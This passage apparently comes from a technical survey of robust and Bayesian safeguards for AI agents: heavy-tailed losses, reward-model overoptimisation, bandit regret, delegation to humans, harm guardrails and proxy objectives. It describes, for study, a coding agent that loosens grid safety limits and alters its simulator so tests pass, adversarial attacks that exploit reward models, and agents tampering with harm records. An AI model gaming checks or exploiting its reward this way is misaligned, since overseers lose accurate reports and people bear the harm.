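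Such a mean is hard to estimate from data. At an index of 1.5, the typical error of a sample average shrinks with the cube root of the sample size, not the square root, so cutting the error tenfold takes 1,000 times as many cases instead of 100. With an index of 1.1, the mean is 11, and 43% of it comes from losses above about 4,300, which occur in about one case in 10,000. A designer who checked 10,000 cases would have a 37% chance of seeing no loss that large.

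An error in the prior can be even harder to see. At an index of 1.5, losses above one million have a probability of one in a billion and contribute only 0.003 to the mean of 3. Now suppose the true prior has about 3.3 millionths of probability above one million, taken evenly from the smaller losses. Losses in that range average 3 million, so the mean rises by about 10, to 13. The KL divergence between the two priors is about

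3.3×10⁻⁶ × ln(3.3×10⁻⁶ / 10⁻⁹) − 3.3×10⁻⁶ ≈ 2.4×10⁻⁵ nats

This is about a third of the KL radius at which the agent in the folder example started asking. Even if the second prior were correct, a designer who checked 10,000 cases would have a 97% chance of seeing no loss above a million.

Moving probability further out can do more damage for a smaller divergence.

| Probability moved | Losses it moves to | New mean | KL divergence (nats) |
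|---|---|---|---|
| 3.3×10⁻⁶ | above one million | 13 | 2.4×10⁻⁵ |
| 3.3×10⁻⁹ | above one billion | 13 | 3.5×10⁻⁸ |
| 3.3×10⁻⁷ | above one trillion | about one million | 8.5×10⁻⁶ |

The highest average loss over any KL set around this prior is infinite, however small the radius, because an opponent can raise the mean as high as they like by moving probability far enough into the tail. If every available action has a tail like this, they all get an infinite score and the robust rule cannot choose between them. If the loss had an exponential distribution with a mean of 3 instead, a radius of 2.4×10⁻⁵ would allow the mean to rise only to 3.02.

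### What other bounds need

If no loss exceeds B, a total variation set of radius ρ adds at most ρB to the average loss. If losses are unbounded, the opponent can put probability ρ on an arbitrarily large loss, so the worst case is infinite even for a normally distributed loss.

A χ² set of radius ρ raises the mean loss by at most √(ρ × variance), but the worst case is finite only if the variance is. With a tail index of 3, the mean is 1.5 and the variance is 0.75, so a radius of 0.01 adds at most 0.09. The worst case over a KL set is still infinite at that index. At an index of 1.5, the variance is infinite, so the worst case over the χ² set is infinite too.

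With a density-ratio set, the kind behind CVaR, the worst-case average loss is finite as long as the mean loss is finite. In the original Pareto example, the average loss over the worst tenth of cases is 13.9.

Zhang, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Tail-Aware Information-Theoretic Bounds for LLM Alignment under Heavy-Tailed Rewards*, study Rényi divergences, a family that includes KL at order 1 and a function of χ² at order 2. Higher orders penalise large density ratios more heavily. Their formula for the distribution with the highest average loss in a Rényi set of order α assumes that |L|^(α/(α−1)) has a finite average. If the loss has a tail index of 1.5, α must be above 3. They also prove an explicit bound, but it covers only tails that fall at least as fast as exp(−x^θ) for some positive θ, which rules out every Pareto distribution.

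The sets that give finite bounds do so because they limit how wrong the prior's tail can be. In the first row of the table, losses above a million become about 3,300 times as likely as under the prior. A density-ratio set with a limit of 10 excludes that change, so its finite bound guarantees nothing if the designer was that wrong about the tail.

Bounds on averaged performance have the same problem. The bound from Simchowitz and colleagues is proportional to B, the largest possible gap between two actions' average rewards. Their version for unbounded average rewards requires a sub-Gaussian prior, meaning one with tails no heavier than a normal distribution's. With two actions, 100 rounds and a total variation distance of 0.001, this version replaces B with the gap between the actions' prior means plus about 17 times a measure of the prior's spread. For a Pareto prior, neither B nor that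 measure of spread is finite.

Proofs based on information, like Russo and Van Roy's, need light tails for the step from a small gain in information to small regret. Zhang and colleagues give an example in which this step fails. A rule picks the largest of many heavy-tailed numbers with a small probability, and otherwise picks one at random. Suppose each number exceeds x with probability exp(−√x), so that the mean is 2. With a million numbers and a 7% chance of picking the largest, the choice carries about 0.74 nats of information about the numbers, yet the average pick is 17. With a trillion numbers and a 3.6% chance, the information is still below one nat and the average pick is 31.

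### Catastrophic Goodhart

Chatbot training is much like the opponent's search within a KL set. The training algorithm looks for a distribution of answers that scores well with a reward model, usually with a penalty based on KL divergence for moving far from the chatbot's original behaviour.

Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso (2024), in *Catastrophic Goodhart*, prove that this penalty can fail. Their title refers to Goodhart's law, that a measure stops being a good one when people make it a target. They show that for any heavy-tailed distribution with a finite mean, and for any M and any ε above zero, some other distribution has a mean above M and a KL divergence from the first of less than ε. The proof generalises the Pareto example. It raises the probability of values above t to c/t, which adds at least about c to the mean and has a KL cost of at most about

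(c/t) × ln(1 / P(X > t))

The penalty falls to zero as t increases if the tail is heavy, because the logarithm then grows more slowly than t. With an exponential tail, the logarithm grows in proportion to t and the penalty does not vanish.

To apply this to chatbots, Kwa and colleagues write the reward model's score as V + X, where V is an answer's true value and X is the reward model's error. If X is heavy-tailed and V is not, some chatbot has an arbitrarily high average score and almost no KL divergence from the original, yet its answers are no better on average. It would behave as before nearly all the time but very occasionally produce a text that scores far above its true value. "Catastrophic" here means only that training achieves nothing.

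The theorem proves that such a chatbot exists, but training may not produce it. Kwa and colleagues think that, with an ordinary penalty, it is more likely that the score and the divergence would both grow, and answers might improve. They worry more about developers who hold the divergence at a fixed value. Once rare exploits produce most of the score, making them more extreme raises the score more than improving ordinary answers does.

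Kwa and colleagues also prove that if V and X are light-tailed and independent, and V has no upper limit, the average true value grows without limit as developers weaken the penalty. This result can fail without independence. Suppose V has a standard normal distribution, and the reward model is exactly right except when V is between −1 and 1, where it makes normally distributed errors with a standard deviation of 2. The errors are light-tailed and average zero at every V, but nearly all of the answers with the very highest scores have a true value of at most 1. Kwa and colleagues expect independence to fail in practice, and they think this explains why other researchers have seen answers get worse under heavy optimisation even though reward models look light-tailed.

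Gui, Shao and colleagues (2026), in *Whether or Where?*, ask what happens when true value has an upper limit. In their setting, a chatbot writes N answers and returns the one with the highest score. Suppose half of all answers are correct, correct answers are worth 1 and wrong ones 0, and the errors are independent of correctness. As N grows, the chance of returning a correct answer behaves as follows:

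- With normally distributed errors, it approaches 100%.
- With Laplace errors, whose tails are exponential, it levels off, at 73% if the errors have a scale of 1.
- With heavy-tailed errors such as Pareto ones, it returns to 50%, the same as choosing at random.

If the errors are larger for bad answers than for good ones, even normally distributed errors can make the result worse than a random choice.

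### How heavy the tails of reward models are

Kwa and colleagues measured two small reward models from that period, with 1.4 and 7 billion parameters. On ordinary text, the larger model's scores looked roughly normally distributed. They also searched for texts that this model would wrongly score highly. If a chatbot had produced the best of these texts 1% of the time, its average score would have risen by about 0.02, with a KL divergence of 13 nats, so the attack was far too weak to exploit the theorem.

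Researchers have found similar results for newer models on ordinary text. *Predicting and improving test-time scaling laws via reward tail-guided search* (2026) collected 5,000 scores from Skywork-Reward-V2, a family of reward models released in 2025, for each of several partly written solutions. A truncated normal distribution closely fit the upper tails of these scores. Zhang and colleagues also describe common open reward models as approximately light-tailed on text like their training data.

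The tail can change once a system starts to optimise the score. Zhang and colleagues trained a small language model to attack one of the Skywork models with token sequences that need not form sensible text. With a KL penalty, the scores developed a heavier upper tail than a normal distribution. As training continued, a separate reward model's ratings of the same outputs rose and then fell. With a Rényi penalty of order 4, the tail was lighter and the ratings levelled off. A tail heavier than a normal distribution's may still be too light for the theorem to apply, but measurements taken before training evidently cannot show whether it will apply once training begins.

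Estimating the shape of a tail is also error-prone. In *Tail-Shape Estimation in LLM Evaluation Is Fragile*, Zhou (2026) studied a classifier's toxicity scores for text from four language models. The estimates at first suggested tails heavier than the Pareto example's. This was an artefact of the classifier's scale, which stops at 1, and disappeared when Zhou converted the scores to log-odds. In a pilot with 2,000 prompts per condition, adding noise to one model appeared to make its tail much heavier. With 30,000 prompts, the difference was about 30 times smaller. Zhou did not study reward models, but a designer who measures the tail of a reward model's errors faces similar problems and also needs to know the true values.

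No finite sample can rule out a fault further into the tail. Gui and colleagues prove that if two reward models differ only in how well their top fraction δ of scores tracks true value, picking the highest-scoring of N answers gives average true values that differ by at most Nδ times the range of true values. A fault in the top ten-thousandth of scores changes the average by at most 0.16% of the range when N is 16, but by up to 63% when N is 10,000. On real data with 32 answers per prompt, they found few failures in the tail, all in programming tasks. This is reassuring for people who choose among 32 answers, but it is little evidence about a system that searches through millions.

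### Heavy-tailed regret from bad luck

Regret can have a heavy tail even when no value hypothesis involves an extreme loss. Because R(θ) averages over the agent's luck, an agent with a low R(θ) can still have a small chance of doing very badly.

Fan and Glynn (2023), in *The Fragility of Optimized Bandit Algorithms*, study agents that repeatedly choose from a fixed list of actions. They consider algorithms whose expected regret grows as slowly as theory allows, in proportion to ln T over T rounds. Suitable versions of Thompson sampling are among them. For many continuous reward distributions, including the normal, they prove that

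P(regret > x) ≈ 1/x

The approximation holds on a logarithmic scale, for x from any small power of T up to a fixed fraction of T. Regret therefore has the tail of a Cauchy distribution, truncated because total regret cannot exceed T rounds' worth of losses. If the formula were exact, regrets between 1,000 and 10,000 would contribute as much to the average as regrets between 100 and 1,000.

The usual cause is that the best action does badly on its first few tries, so the agent mistakes it for a poor one and rarely tries it again. This takes only about ln T unlucky results, and the probability of getting that many decreases as a power of T. Overrating a poor action for most of the T rounds would take about T lucky results, which is exponentially unlikely.

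When rewards are either 0 or 1, the tail is lighter but still follows a power law. If two actions succeed 60% and 50% of the time, the probability of regret above x falls no faster than about x^(−1.32). The exponent approaches −1 as the two success rates get closer.

Underestimating the noise in the feedback makes the tail of the regret distribution heavier. Suppose the agent assumes normally distributed rewards with half their actual variance, perhaps because it overestimates how consistent people's ratings are. The probability of a regret above x then falls only as x^(−0.5), and expected regret grows nearly as fast as √T, or faster. Fan and Glynn show that this also happens with Thompson sampling.

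More exploration makes the tail lighter. For algorithms that pick the action with the highest plausible value, Fan and Glynn show that exploring 1 + b times as much changes the tail to x^(−(1+b)) or lighter. They also show that any algorithm with such a tail must have at least 1 + b times the minimum expected regret. Doubling expected regret therefore reduces the chance of regret above 1,000 from roughly one in a thousand to roughly one in a million.

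*Regret Distribution in Stochastic Bandits* (Simchi-Levi, Zheng and Zhu, 2023) derives the best possible trade-off when expected regret grows faster than ln T. The table applies that paper's rates to a million rounds, with Fan and Glynn's in the first row. It leaves out constant and logarithmic factors, which can be large.

| Growth of expected regret in a fixed problem | Expected regret | Chance of losing a fixed share of everything at stake |
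|---|---|---|
| ln T | 14 | 10⁻⁶ |
| T^(1/4) | 32 | 2×10⁻¹⁴ |
| √T | 1,000 | 10⁻⁴³⁴ |

Even the last row allows the best possible order of worst-case regret, which is also √T. The agent only has to give up its very low expected regret on easy problems. Simchi-Levi and colleagues achieve these rates by making the agent wait longer before it discards an action. When expected regret grows as a power of T, misjudging the noise does little harm. However, the extra exploration is acceptable only if trying an action does no lasting damage. For example, an agent that deletes folders to learn whether people miss them would cause the losses it was meant to prevent.

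### Whether bounded utilities solve the problem

The infinities above depend on losses without an upper limit, and one could reasonably object that no household can lose an infinite amount. Kwa and colleagues likewise acknowledge that a chatbot can produce only finitely many texts of a given length, so its scores have a maximum and cannot be strictly heavy-tailed. They call a distribution effectively heavy-tailed if its values get large enough and a heavy-tailed distribution describes them well.

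Capping the loss makes every average and every robust bound finite, but the bound may then depend mainly on the cap. The next table gives the highest average Pareto loss over a KL set with a radius of 2.4×10⁻⁵, with the loss capped at each of three levels.

| Largest possible loss | Average under the prior | Highest average over the KL set |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 2.94 | 3.02 |
| One million | 3.00 | 6.5 |
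| One billion | 3.00 | about 1,450 |

The middle column hardly changes, which supports averaging, but this relies on the prior being right about events with a probability of one in a billion. The robust bound doesn't rely on such small probabilities, but a designer who doesn't know whether the largest loss is a million or a billion cannot say whether the bound is 6.5 or 1,450. Simchowitz and colleagues' bound has the same difficulty. If B is a million, it guarantees a loss of less than 1 over 100 rounds only if the prior is within a total variation distance of 5×10⁻¹¹ of the true one.

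The objection is strongest when losses have a known and modest limit, such as the price of a replacement drive. When they don't, a designer can impose one by clipping, or treating every loss above some level as equal to that level. Kwa and colleagues note that researchers who train agents on Atari games routinely clip rewards, and that clipping can be harmless when the reward is only a stand-in for what the designer wants. But they also give the example of a stock-trading agent, which would have no reason to take huge gains or losses into account if its rewards were clipped, even though financial returns are heavy-tailed.

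Clipping has a similar effect on the agent with the folder. If the designer clips losses at 100, the loss under hypothesis C falls from 500 to 100. The averaging agent then starts asking when the probability that the recordings are irreplaceable reaches about 0.7%, instead of 0.14%. Clipping at 10 raises this threshold to 6.4%. The household would still lose 500, but the agent's calculated regret, and any bound based on it, would look better. The agent would also assign the same loss to destroying one family's recordings as to destroying a whole archive, since both losses exceed the limit.

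## Rare value hypotheses under which the AI's action is a catastrophe

Even when losses have a modest upper limit, an agent may do harm that later learning cannot undo. The regret bounds for Thompson sampling assume that every round offers the same choices, so a mistake loses a little reward and teaches the agent something useful. But an agent that has deleted a family's only recordings cannot use what it learns to get them back. Turner gives the example of a factory robot that breaks expensive equipment because its reward function was wrong. The equipment stays broken even though the designers can correct the reward function immediately.

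### Traps and delegation

*Delegative Reinforcement Learning* (Kosoy, 2019) calls a state a trap if entering it makes an agent's regret grow in proportion to the length of the task. Suppose that in one world, an agent earns 1 per round as long as it takes action a, but taking action b even once leaves it with 0 per round forever. In another world, the two actions are swapped. If the agent's first action is a with probability q, its expected regret over T rounds is at least about (1 − q)T in the first world and qT in the second. These add up to T, so its worst-case regret is at least about T/2, however well it learns. A good prior reduces the average regret, but that regret still grows in proportion to T. If the first world really has a probability of 99.9%, an agent that always takes action a has a Bayesian regret of about T/1,000.

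Theorists usually avoid this problem by assuming there are no traps, or that the world resets after each episode. Kosoy warns that algorithms designed under these assumptions tend to enter every trap they encounter, because they keep trying actions to see what happens.

Kosoy's own solution is to let the agent hand any decision to a human adviser. The adviser never enters a trap and has at least a small chance of choosing the best long-term action. The agent starts with N equally likely hypotheses, each about how the world works and what the adviser would do. As in Thompson sampling, it draws a hypothesis from its posterior and follows the best policy under that hypothesis for a while. Before each action, the agent checks whether, under every hypothesis it still considers possible, the adviser might take that action. If so, the action is safe, because the adviser avoids traps. Otherwise the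 agent delegates and watches what the adviser does.

Suppose a household's agent favors deleting the old folder, but under hypothesis C the household has irreplaceable recordings and would never delete it. The agent leaves the decision to the household. If the household deletes the folder, the agent can rule out hypothesis C and handle similar folders itself. Each delegation is informative on average, and the agent has only ln N nats of uncertainty to resolve, so it doesn't need to delegate often. Ignoring constants, an agent planning over 10,000 rounds delegates about 10 times and loses about 0.1 per round. Over 100 million rounds, it delegates about 100 times and loses about 0.01 per round.

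The agent also discards any hypothesis whose posterior probability falls below a threshold, since otherwise the slightest doubt would force it to delegate. It therefore has a small chance of discarding the true hypothesis and then entering a trap. Kosoy bounds the average regret over the N hypotheses. The bound for any single hypothesis is N times larger, which amounts to dividing by its prior probability. With a suitable threshold, the worst-case bound grows with N^1.5. Even if all its other factors equal 1, this bound is informative only when the horizon exceeds a million rounds for 10 hypotheses and 10¹⁸ rounds for 1,000.

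The theorem is also hard to apply to human values. Kosoy's agent knows its reward function and is uncertain only about the world and the adviser, so it always knows how well it is doing. A household's agent may never find out what the recordings meant to anyone. The assumption about the adviser can fail too. A household that has forgotten what is in the folder might delete it when the agent delegates, and the agent would wrongly conclude that such folders are safe to delete.

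### An agent that respects precedent

In *Pessimism About Unknown Unknowns Inspires Conservatism* (Cohen and Hutter, 2020), each of the agent's world-models predicts both observations and rewards, so different models can describe different human values and the agent does not need to know in advance how rewards arise. The agent selects models in order of posterior probability, starting with the most likely, until their combined probability exceeds a threshold β. It then chooses the policy with the highest worst-case expected reward across the selected models.

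Such an agent avoids anything new, so it can also defer to a mentor, such as a human. It draws one world-model and one model of the mentor from its posterior, and uses them to estimate what the mentor would achieve. The agent defers if this is higher, by more than a random margin, than its pessimistic estimate of what it would achieve itself. It also defers if every available policy has a pessimistic value of zero. Cohen and Hutter prove that the agent eventually does at least as well as the mentor, and that the probability of deferring falls to zero.

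Their safety result concerns any event E that has never happened, such as deleting a folder without opening it. With probability at least

1 − (1 − β) / (c × w)

the agent never causes E for the first time by its own choice. Here w is the prior probability of the true world-model. The number c compares this with the prior probability of a "doomed" model, which matches the true one until E happens and then predicts zero reward forever.

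The proof works because no evidence can separate the two models before E happens, so the doomed model always has c times the posterior probability of the true one. The true model's posterior is unlikely ever to fall far below w, by the martingale argument that Liu and Li use. If β is close enough to 1, the doomed model remains among those the agent considers, and any policy that immediately causes E has a pessimistic value of zero. The agent then picks another policy or defers.

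The required β can be very close to 1. If w is 1% and c is 0.001, the formula guarantees a 99% chance of safety only if β is at least 0.9999999. With β at 95%, it guarantees nothing. Cohen and Hutter point out that designers can raise w by letting the mentor act for a while first and using the resulting posterior as the new prior. But this would not raise c, because a mentor who never causes E provides no evidence about what would follow E.

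The result's main attraction is that designers don't have to describe E or even think of it. But a program must be able to determine from the agent's history and next action whether E is about to happen. "Deleting an unopened folder" meets this condition, while "deleting irreplaceable recordings" does not if the agent has never opened the folder that holds them. The result also doesn't rule out the mentor causing E, or the agent repeating it afterwards. Cohen and Hutter acknowledge that their agent is computationally intractable unless its class of models is very simple.

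### Looking for a cautious but plausible hypothesis

A designer could instead leave the agent as it is and add a guardrail that blocks actions with too high a risk of harm. The true risk depends on which hypothesis is true, and the designer doesn't know that. *Can a Bayesian Oracle Prevent Harm from an Agent?* (Bengio, Cohen and colleagues, 2024) compares the problem to consulting a committee in which one unidentified member has the correct theory. A majority vote could overrule that member. It would be safe to use the highest risk that any member predicts, but then even the least plausible theory could block an action. The paper therefore looks for a hypothesis that predicts harm and is also reasonably plausible.

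Their simpler method assumes that the data are i.i.d., meaning that each observation is an independent draw from the same distribution. It picks the hypothesis with the largest product

posterior probability × predicted probability of harm

and uses that hypothesis's predicted risk. If the prior gives the truth any weight and no two hypotheses predict exactly the same data, this risk is eventually at least as high as the true one. With enough data, the truth has the highest posterior probability, so a hypothesis with a larger product must predict at least as much harm.

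The result doesn't specify how much data is enough, which matters in the folder example. Suppose deletion causes serious harm with certainty under C, and with probability 0.2% under A and B because the agent might pick the wrong folder. Before any feedback, the products are 0.0018 for A, about 0.0002 for B and 0.001 for C. The method picks A and estimates the risk at 0.2%, so a guardrail with a limit of 1% allows the deletion. If the probability of harm were zero under A and B, the method would pick C and block the deletion, however unlikely C was.

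An agent's actions usually affect what it observes next, so its data are not i.i.d. For this case, Bengio and colleagues keep every hypothesis whose posterior probability is at least a fraction α of the combined probability of itself and all those ranked above it. The guardrail uses the highest risk that any of these hypotheses predicts. If

α < δ × (prior probability of the truth)

then with probability at least 1 − δ, this figure is never below the true risk at any time. By the same martingale argument, the truth is at least that likely to remain in the set throughout.

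To protect a household that holds C, with 95% confidence in that protection, the designer needs an α below 0.05 × 0.001 = 0.00005. At an α of 1%, the guardrail would exclude C from the start, and the guarantee would cover only hypotheses with a prior probability above 20%. By choosing α and δ, the designer in effect chooses the rarest values that the guarantee protects. Bengio and colleagues also give a weaker bound, which divides the largest product by δ times the prior probability of the true hypothesis. In the folder example, this bound on the risk of harm is 36, which is useless because no probability can exceed 1.

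The stronger bound was tested in a simulation with 1,024 equally likely reward functions, in which unusually high rewards caused an explosion. At larger values of α, the estimated risk was at least as high as the true risk much more often than the theorem guarantees, but mostly because of the safer actions. For actions with a true risk of 50%, the estimates at large α were usually too low, so a good overall rate can hide failures on dangerous actions.

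The guardrail also needs a source of information about harm. Bengio and colleagues compare two hypotheses, that a signal appears when harm occurs and that it appears when someone records harm. The two hypotheses make the same predictions as long as the recording works, so data cannot distinguish them. With a small enough α, the guardrail probably keeps both. If one of them treats tampering with the records as harmful, an agent could avoid even a first instance of tampering.

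### Whether regret is the right measure

All of these methods need a way to distinguish catastrophes from ordinary mistakes, and regret does not provide one. Marklund and colleagues object, in their November 2026 paper on defining catastrophe, that regret measures the distance from the best possible outcome, which a very capable AI could make extremely good. Suppose people's situation is worth 8 without AI, 1,000 with the best possible AI and −1,000 with a malicious one. The table also gives Turner's proportional regret, the share of attainable value that the AI loses.

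| What the AI does | Value | Regret | Proportional regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| Achieves half of the maximum | 500 | 500 | 25% |
| Nothing | 8 | 992 | 49.6% |
| Destroys everything people have built | 0 | 1,000 | 50% |

By either measure, doing nothing looks almost as bad as destroying everything. If the best possible AI could achieve a value of only 9, destroying everything would have a regret of 9. A bound on regret therefore doesn't show whether people would be better off without the AI.

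Marklund and colleagues propose two other reference points. The baseline value is what people can expect if nobody deploys the agent. Anything below it is harmful but not necessarily catastrophic, as when a robot knocks over a vase. The orthogonal value is what they can expect if the world follows a path that has nothing to do with their preferences. More precisely, it is the expected value of a path that is independent of the true reward function and follows the probability distribution with the shortest computer program. For any η between 0 and 1, an expected value V is η-catastrophic if

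V ≤ η × (orthogonal value) + (1 − η) × (baseline value)

With a baseline of 8 and an orthogonal value of 0, an AI is 50%-catastrophic if its expected value is 4 or less.

Marklund and colleagues illustrate the definition with a player who has spent a long time building a city in the computer game Minecraft. A very short program can fill every cell of the game world with a random block, which would leave no buildings or parks. This outcome is far worse than the baseline but far better than the worst case, such as a city of giant spiders for a designer who is afraid of them. They want the definition to capture such outcomes because they worry more about an AI that ignores people's values than about one that hates them. They acknowledge that the simplest distribution depends on the programming language, and that someone could contrive a language in which the ideal city has the shortest description.

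The definition can also miss rare catastrophes because V, like Bayesian regret, is an average over the designer's prior. Suppose an agent leaves things as they are under most value hypotheses but destroys everything of value under one hypothesis whose prior probability is 0.1%. Its expected value falls from 8 to 7.992, which is only 0.1%-catastrophic. To protect people who hold the rare values, a designer would have to calculate the reference points and the agent's performance separately for each hypothesis.

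### How much a designer has to specify

An averaging agent that has stopped learning acts on its average reward function, which is then a fixed proxy for what people want. In *Consequentialist Objectives and Catastrophe* (March 2026), Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy ask how much information such a proxy needs. They consider an agent that knows its environment and chooses the policy that scores best on the proxy. In one example, a coding agent manages an electricity grid with the goal of reducing outages while passing simulated tests. Most outages are protective shutdowns, so the agent loosens the safety limits and then changes the simulator so that the tests still pass.

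The safety threshold lies between two levels of performance. The upper level is the highest average value that a policy chosen without information can achieve. An example of such a policy is a robot with random controls, which falls over and lies there. The lower level is the performance of a superintelligent agent that pursues a goal unrelated to people's values. In the settings of concern, random behaviour is harmless, while skilled pursuit of the wrong goal is disastrous.

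Let v be the safety threshold, and let u be the average value of optimising the best unrelated goal plus half the standard deviation of the results. Both lie between 0 and 1. If the agent's average value is at least v, the proxy must contain at least

(1/a) × [v log₂(v/u) + (1 − v) log₂((1 − v)/(1 − u))]

bits of information about the true reward function. The number a is the highest probability, averaged over environments, with which a capable agent could bring about any one particular outcome. If v is 0.5 and u is 0.001, the bracket is about 4 bits. If a is one in a billion, the proxy needs at least 4 billion bits.

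The designer needs so much information because they don't know which outcomes will be possible. Suppose the outcomes fall into a billion groups, and the agent can reach only one of them. A proxy that identifies a good outcome in only one group is then almost certainly useless, so it must identify good outcomes in a large share of the groups. For the grid agent, Marklund and colleagues suggest that describing one outcome could take terabytes, and that a safe proxy might have to cover millions or billions of outcomes.

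The theorem assumes that the values of different outcomes are independent, so learning about one tells the agent nothing about another. Real values are often related. For example, someone who wants to keep a recording of a wedding probably also wants to keep a second copy with a slightly different file name. Marklund and colleagues extend the result to groups of similar outcomes that all have the same value, and argue that the required information could still be enormous. But they assume that an agent can reach all the outcomes in a group equally easily. If people cared only about a few broad features, such as whether the recordings survive, the agent could nearly always reach an outcome with the desired feature, and the bound on the required information would be only a few bits. The result is therefore a serious warning for complex values that designers cannot summarise, but a much weaker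 one for values with a simple structure.

They also prove that limiting the agent can help. With any amount of information, however small, some proxy makes the agent better on average than the best uninformed policy if a penalty keeps it close enough to uninformed behaviour. The result requires some of the best uninformed policies to do better than others in the true environment. Updating the proxy after deployment would also reduce the burden, because the theorem covers only proxies that designers fix in advance. The November paper also criticises defining catastrophe by what a competent agent with an unrelated goal would achieve, because this depends on non-obvious facts about the environment.

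Small errors in a proxy can cause catastrophe even when the proxy contains a lot of information. In *Fragility of Value under Imperfect Alignment*, Cross, Cymbalista and colleagues (2026) call a proxy catastrophic if optimising it ever more strongly drives human value to its lowest possible level. In their example, a railway agent sets two switches. People value the four possible settings at 0.9, 0.7, 0.4 and 0, and the last causes a crash. If the proxy matches the first three values but assigns 1 to the crash, a strong optimiser chooses the crash.

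When there are finitely many states and people consider none of them perfect, a single error is provably enough for a catastrophic proxy to exist. Twenty switches, for example, have about a million settings, and training would have to get every one right to rule out such a proxy. If people consider some states perfect, a catastrophic proxy must misjudge all of those and at least one other. When states vary continuously, a catastrophic proxy exists however small the permitted error, because a narrow spike in the proxy's values at the worst state affects almost none of the others.

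Even a proxy that includes everything people care about can fail if it weights those things wrongly. Cross and colleagues describe a restaurant agent that values both the number of meals and customer satisfaction. If it overweights the number of meals, it may sacrifice satisfaction completely.

These theorems show that catastrophic proxies exist, but not that training is likely to produce them. Cross and colleagues describe the proxy with a spike as unnatural, and say that estimating the danger would require a prior over the proxies that training might produce. Such a prior could favour simple functions, but which functions count as simple again depends on the choice of programming language.

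### Tiny probabilities and vast stakes

Giving more weight to rare catastrophes creates the opposite danger, that far-fetched hypotheses determine the agent's action regardless of what the household probably wants. Suppose the designer adds a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion, under which deleting the folder loses a trillion units. This hypothesis adds 1,000 to the average regret of deleting, while everything else in the example contributes only 0.698. If someone then adds an equally unlikely hypothesis under which asking loses two trillion, the agent deletes the folder after all.

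Philosophers call a view fanatical if it prefers a tiny chance of a large enough gain to any guaranteed modest gain. A common argument for fanaticism uses a series of trades, each of which reduces the chance of success by 1% of its current level and multiplies the prize by ten. Each trade looks attractive, but after a thousand of them the chance of winning anything is about one in 23,000. Anyone who stops along the way has to refuse a trade that looks almost exactly like the ones they accepted. Cross and colleagues cite Wilkinson (2022), who argues that a coherent value system must accept such gambles, and Bottomley and Williamson (2025), who reject that argument.

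The dispute matters for worst-case methods too. An agent that minimises worst-case regret ignores the one-in-a-billion probability, so a far-fetched hypothesis influences it even more than it influences an averaging agent. Bengio and colleagues raise a related concern about their guardrail, that some simple hypotheses might predict harm from harmless actions and remain consistent with any amount of data. They leave open how to limit the resulting overcaution.

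### Rescaling one value hypothesis

Large stakes are hard to interpret because regret depends on the units of reward, and reward functions have no natural unit. The table shows how rescaling one hypothesis affects the choice between deleting the folder and asking first.

| Change to the rewards | Average regret: delete, ask | Averaging agent | Worst-case regret: delete, ask | Worst-case agent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
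| None | 0.698, 0.9 | Deletes | 500, 1 | Asks |
| C multiplied by 10 | 5.198, 0.9 | Asks | 5,000, 1 | Asks |
| A multiplied by 1,000 | 0.698, 900 | Deletes | 500, 1,000 | Deletes |

Feedback may not determine the right scale for the rewards. In the choice formula that Jeon and colleagues use, only the product of β and the reward affects behaviour. Multiplying a person's rewards by ten and dividing β by ten would therefore leave their choices unchanged. More feedback could reveal which hypothesis is true, but the agent must decide how to weigh the hypotheses against each other before it finds out.

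When the hypotheses describe different households, choosing a scale means deciding how much one household's loss counts against another's. When they describe a single household, the designer might measure regret in a unit such as an hour of the household's time, but this works only if the unit has the same value under every hypothesis. On this scale, losing the recordings would have a regret of 500 if the household would give up 500 hours to avoid it.

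### Normalising, capping and ignoring

When the hypotheses have no shared unit, designers can normalise them, for example by setting the value of the worst outcome to 0 and the best to 1 under each, as Cross and colleagues do in their continuous model. This prevents a hypothesis from gaining influence just because its numbers are larger. But when there are only two actions, normalising removes information about the size of a loss, just as proportional regret does.

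Including more outcomes lets the size of a loss count, but it also lets options that nobody is considering affect the decision. Suppose the list of outcomes includes wiping the whole drive, which nobody has proposed, with a loss of 1,000 under every hypothesis. The normalised averages are 0.0007 for deleting the folder and 0.0009 for asking, so the agent deletes it. If wiping the drive would instead lose 10,000 under A, the figure for asking falls to 0.00009 and the agent asks. A designer could divide by the typical spread of values instead of the full range, but would then have to decide how to weight each outcome.

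Capping the possible loss limits how much any hypothesis can add to the average loss. If no loss exceeds 1,000, a hypothesis with a probability of one in a billion adds at most a millionth. Cohen and Hutter's agent has such a cap because its rewards lie between 0 and 1. One objection is that a cap makes sense only after the designer has chosen a unit. Another is that the agent becomes reckless near the cap. If losses already total 990 and the cap is 1,000, the agent would accept a 50% chance of losing another million to avoid a certain loss of 6, because it expects a total of 995 from the gamble and 996 from the certain loss.

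A designer can also ignore hypotheses below some probability, which requires no common unit. Kosoy's agent discards unlikely hypotheses, Cohen and Hutter's agent keeps only the most likely models, and Bengio and colleagues' guardrail uses α for the same purpose. People with sufficiently rare values then lose their protection, and which people lose it can depend on how the designer divides up the hypotheses. At an α of 0.05%, the guardrail initially keeps C. If the designer splits C into ten equally likely versions for different kinds of recordings, each has a probability of 0.01% and the guardrail ignores them all. Cohen and Hutter's rule is less sensitive to this because its threshold, β, applies to the total probability of the models it keeps. With β at 99.95%, it would keep six of the ten versions.

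Small risks also add up over many decisions. If an agent ignores an independent one-in-a-million risk of catastrophe in each of a million households, the chance of at least one catastrophe is about 63%. To keep that chance below 1%, the designer would have to lower the threshold for ignoring a risk to about one in 100 million, which could readmit many of the far-fetched hypotheses it was meant to exclude.

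## What protection against a wrong prior costs in experiments

Researchers have tested several of these protections on language models, mostly small ones. These systems usually have a reward model instead of an explicit prior. The reward model is a single best guess about what people prefer, and the designer guards against a set of reward functions near that guess or a set of changes to the data used to train it. An experiment can measure how much the protection helps when the guess is wrong and how much it reduces performance when the guess is right.

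### Guarding regret instead of reward

Training a chatbot against a reward model can keep raising its score long after its answers have stopped improving. Wang, Liu and Blanchet (2026), in *Wasserstein Distributionally Robust Regret Optimization for Reinforcement Learning from Human Feedback*, try to prevent this by allowing for errors in the scores. For each prompt, the true scores may differ from the reward model's by at most δ in total across all possible answers. They define the allowed errors using a Wasserstein set of distributions over reward functions, which reduces to this limit because a policy's average reward depends only on each answer's mean score.

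A designer could then maximise the lowest average reward over the set or minimise the highest regret. Suppose δ is 2 and the reward model scores a prompt's three possible answers at 3, 2 and 1.

| How often the chatbot gives each answer | Average score | Lowest possible average reward | Highest possible regret |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100%, 0%, 0% | 3 | 1 | 1 |
| 75%, 25%, 0% | 2.75 | 1.25 | 0.75 |
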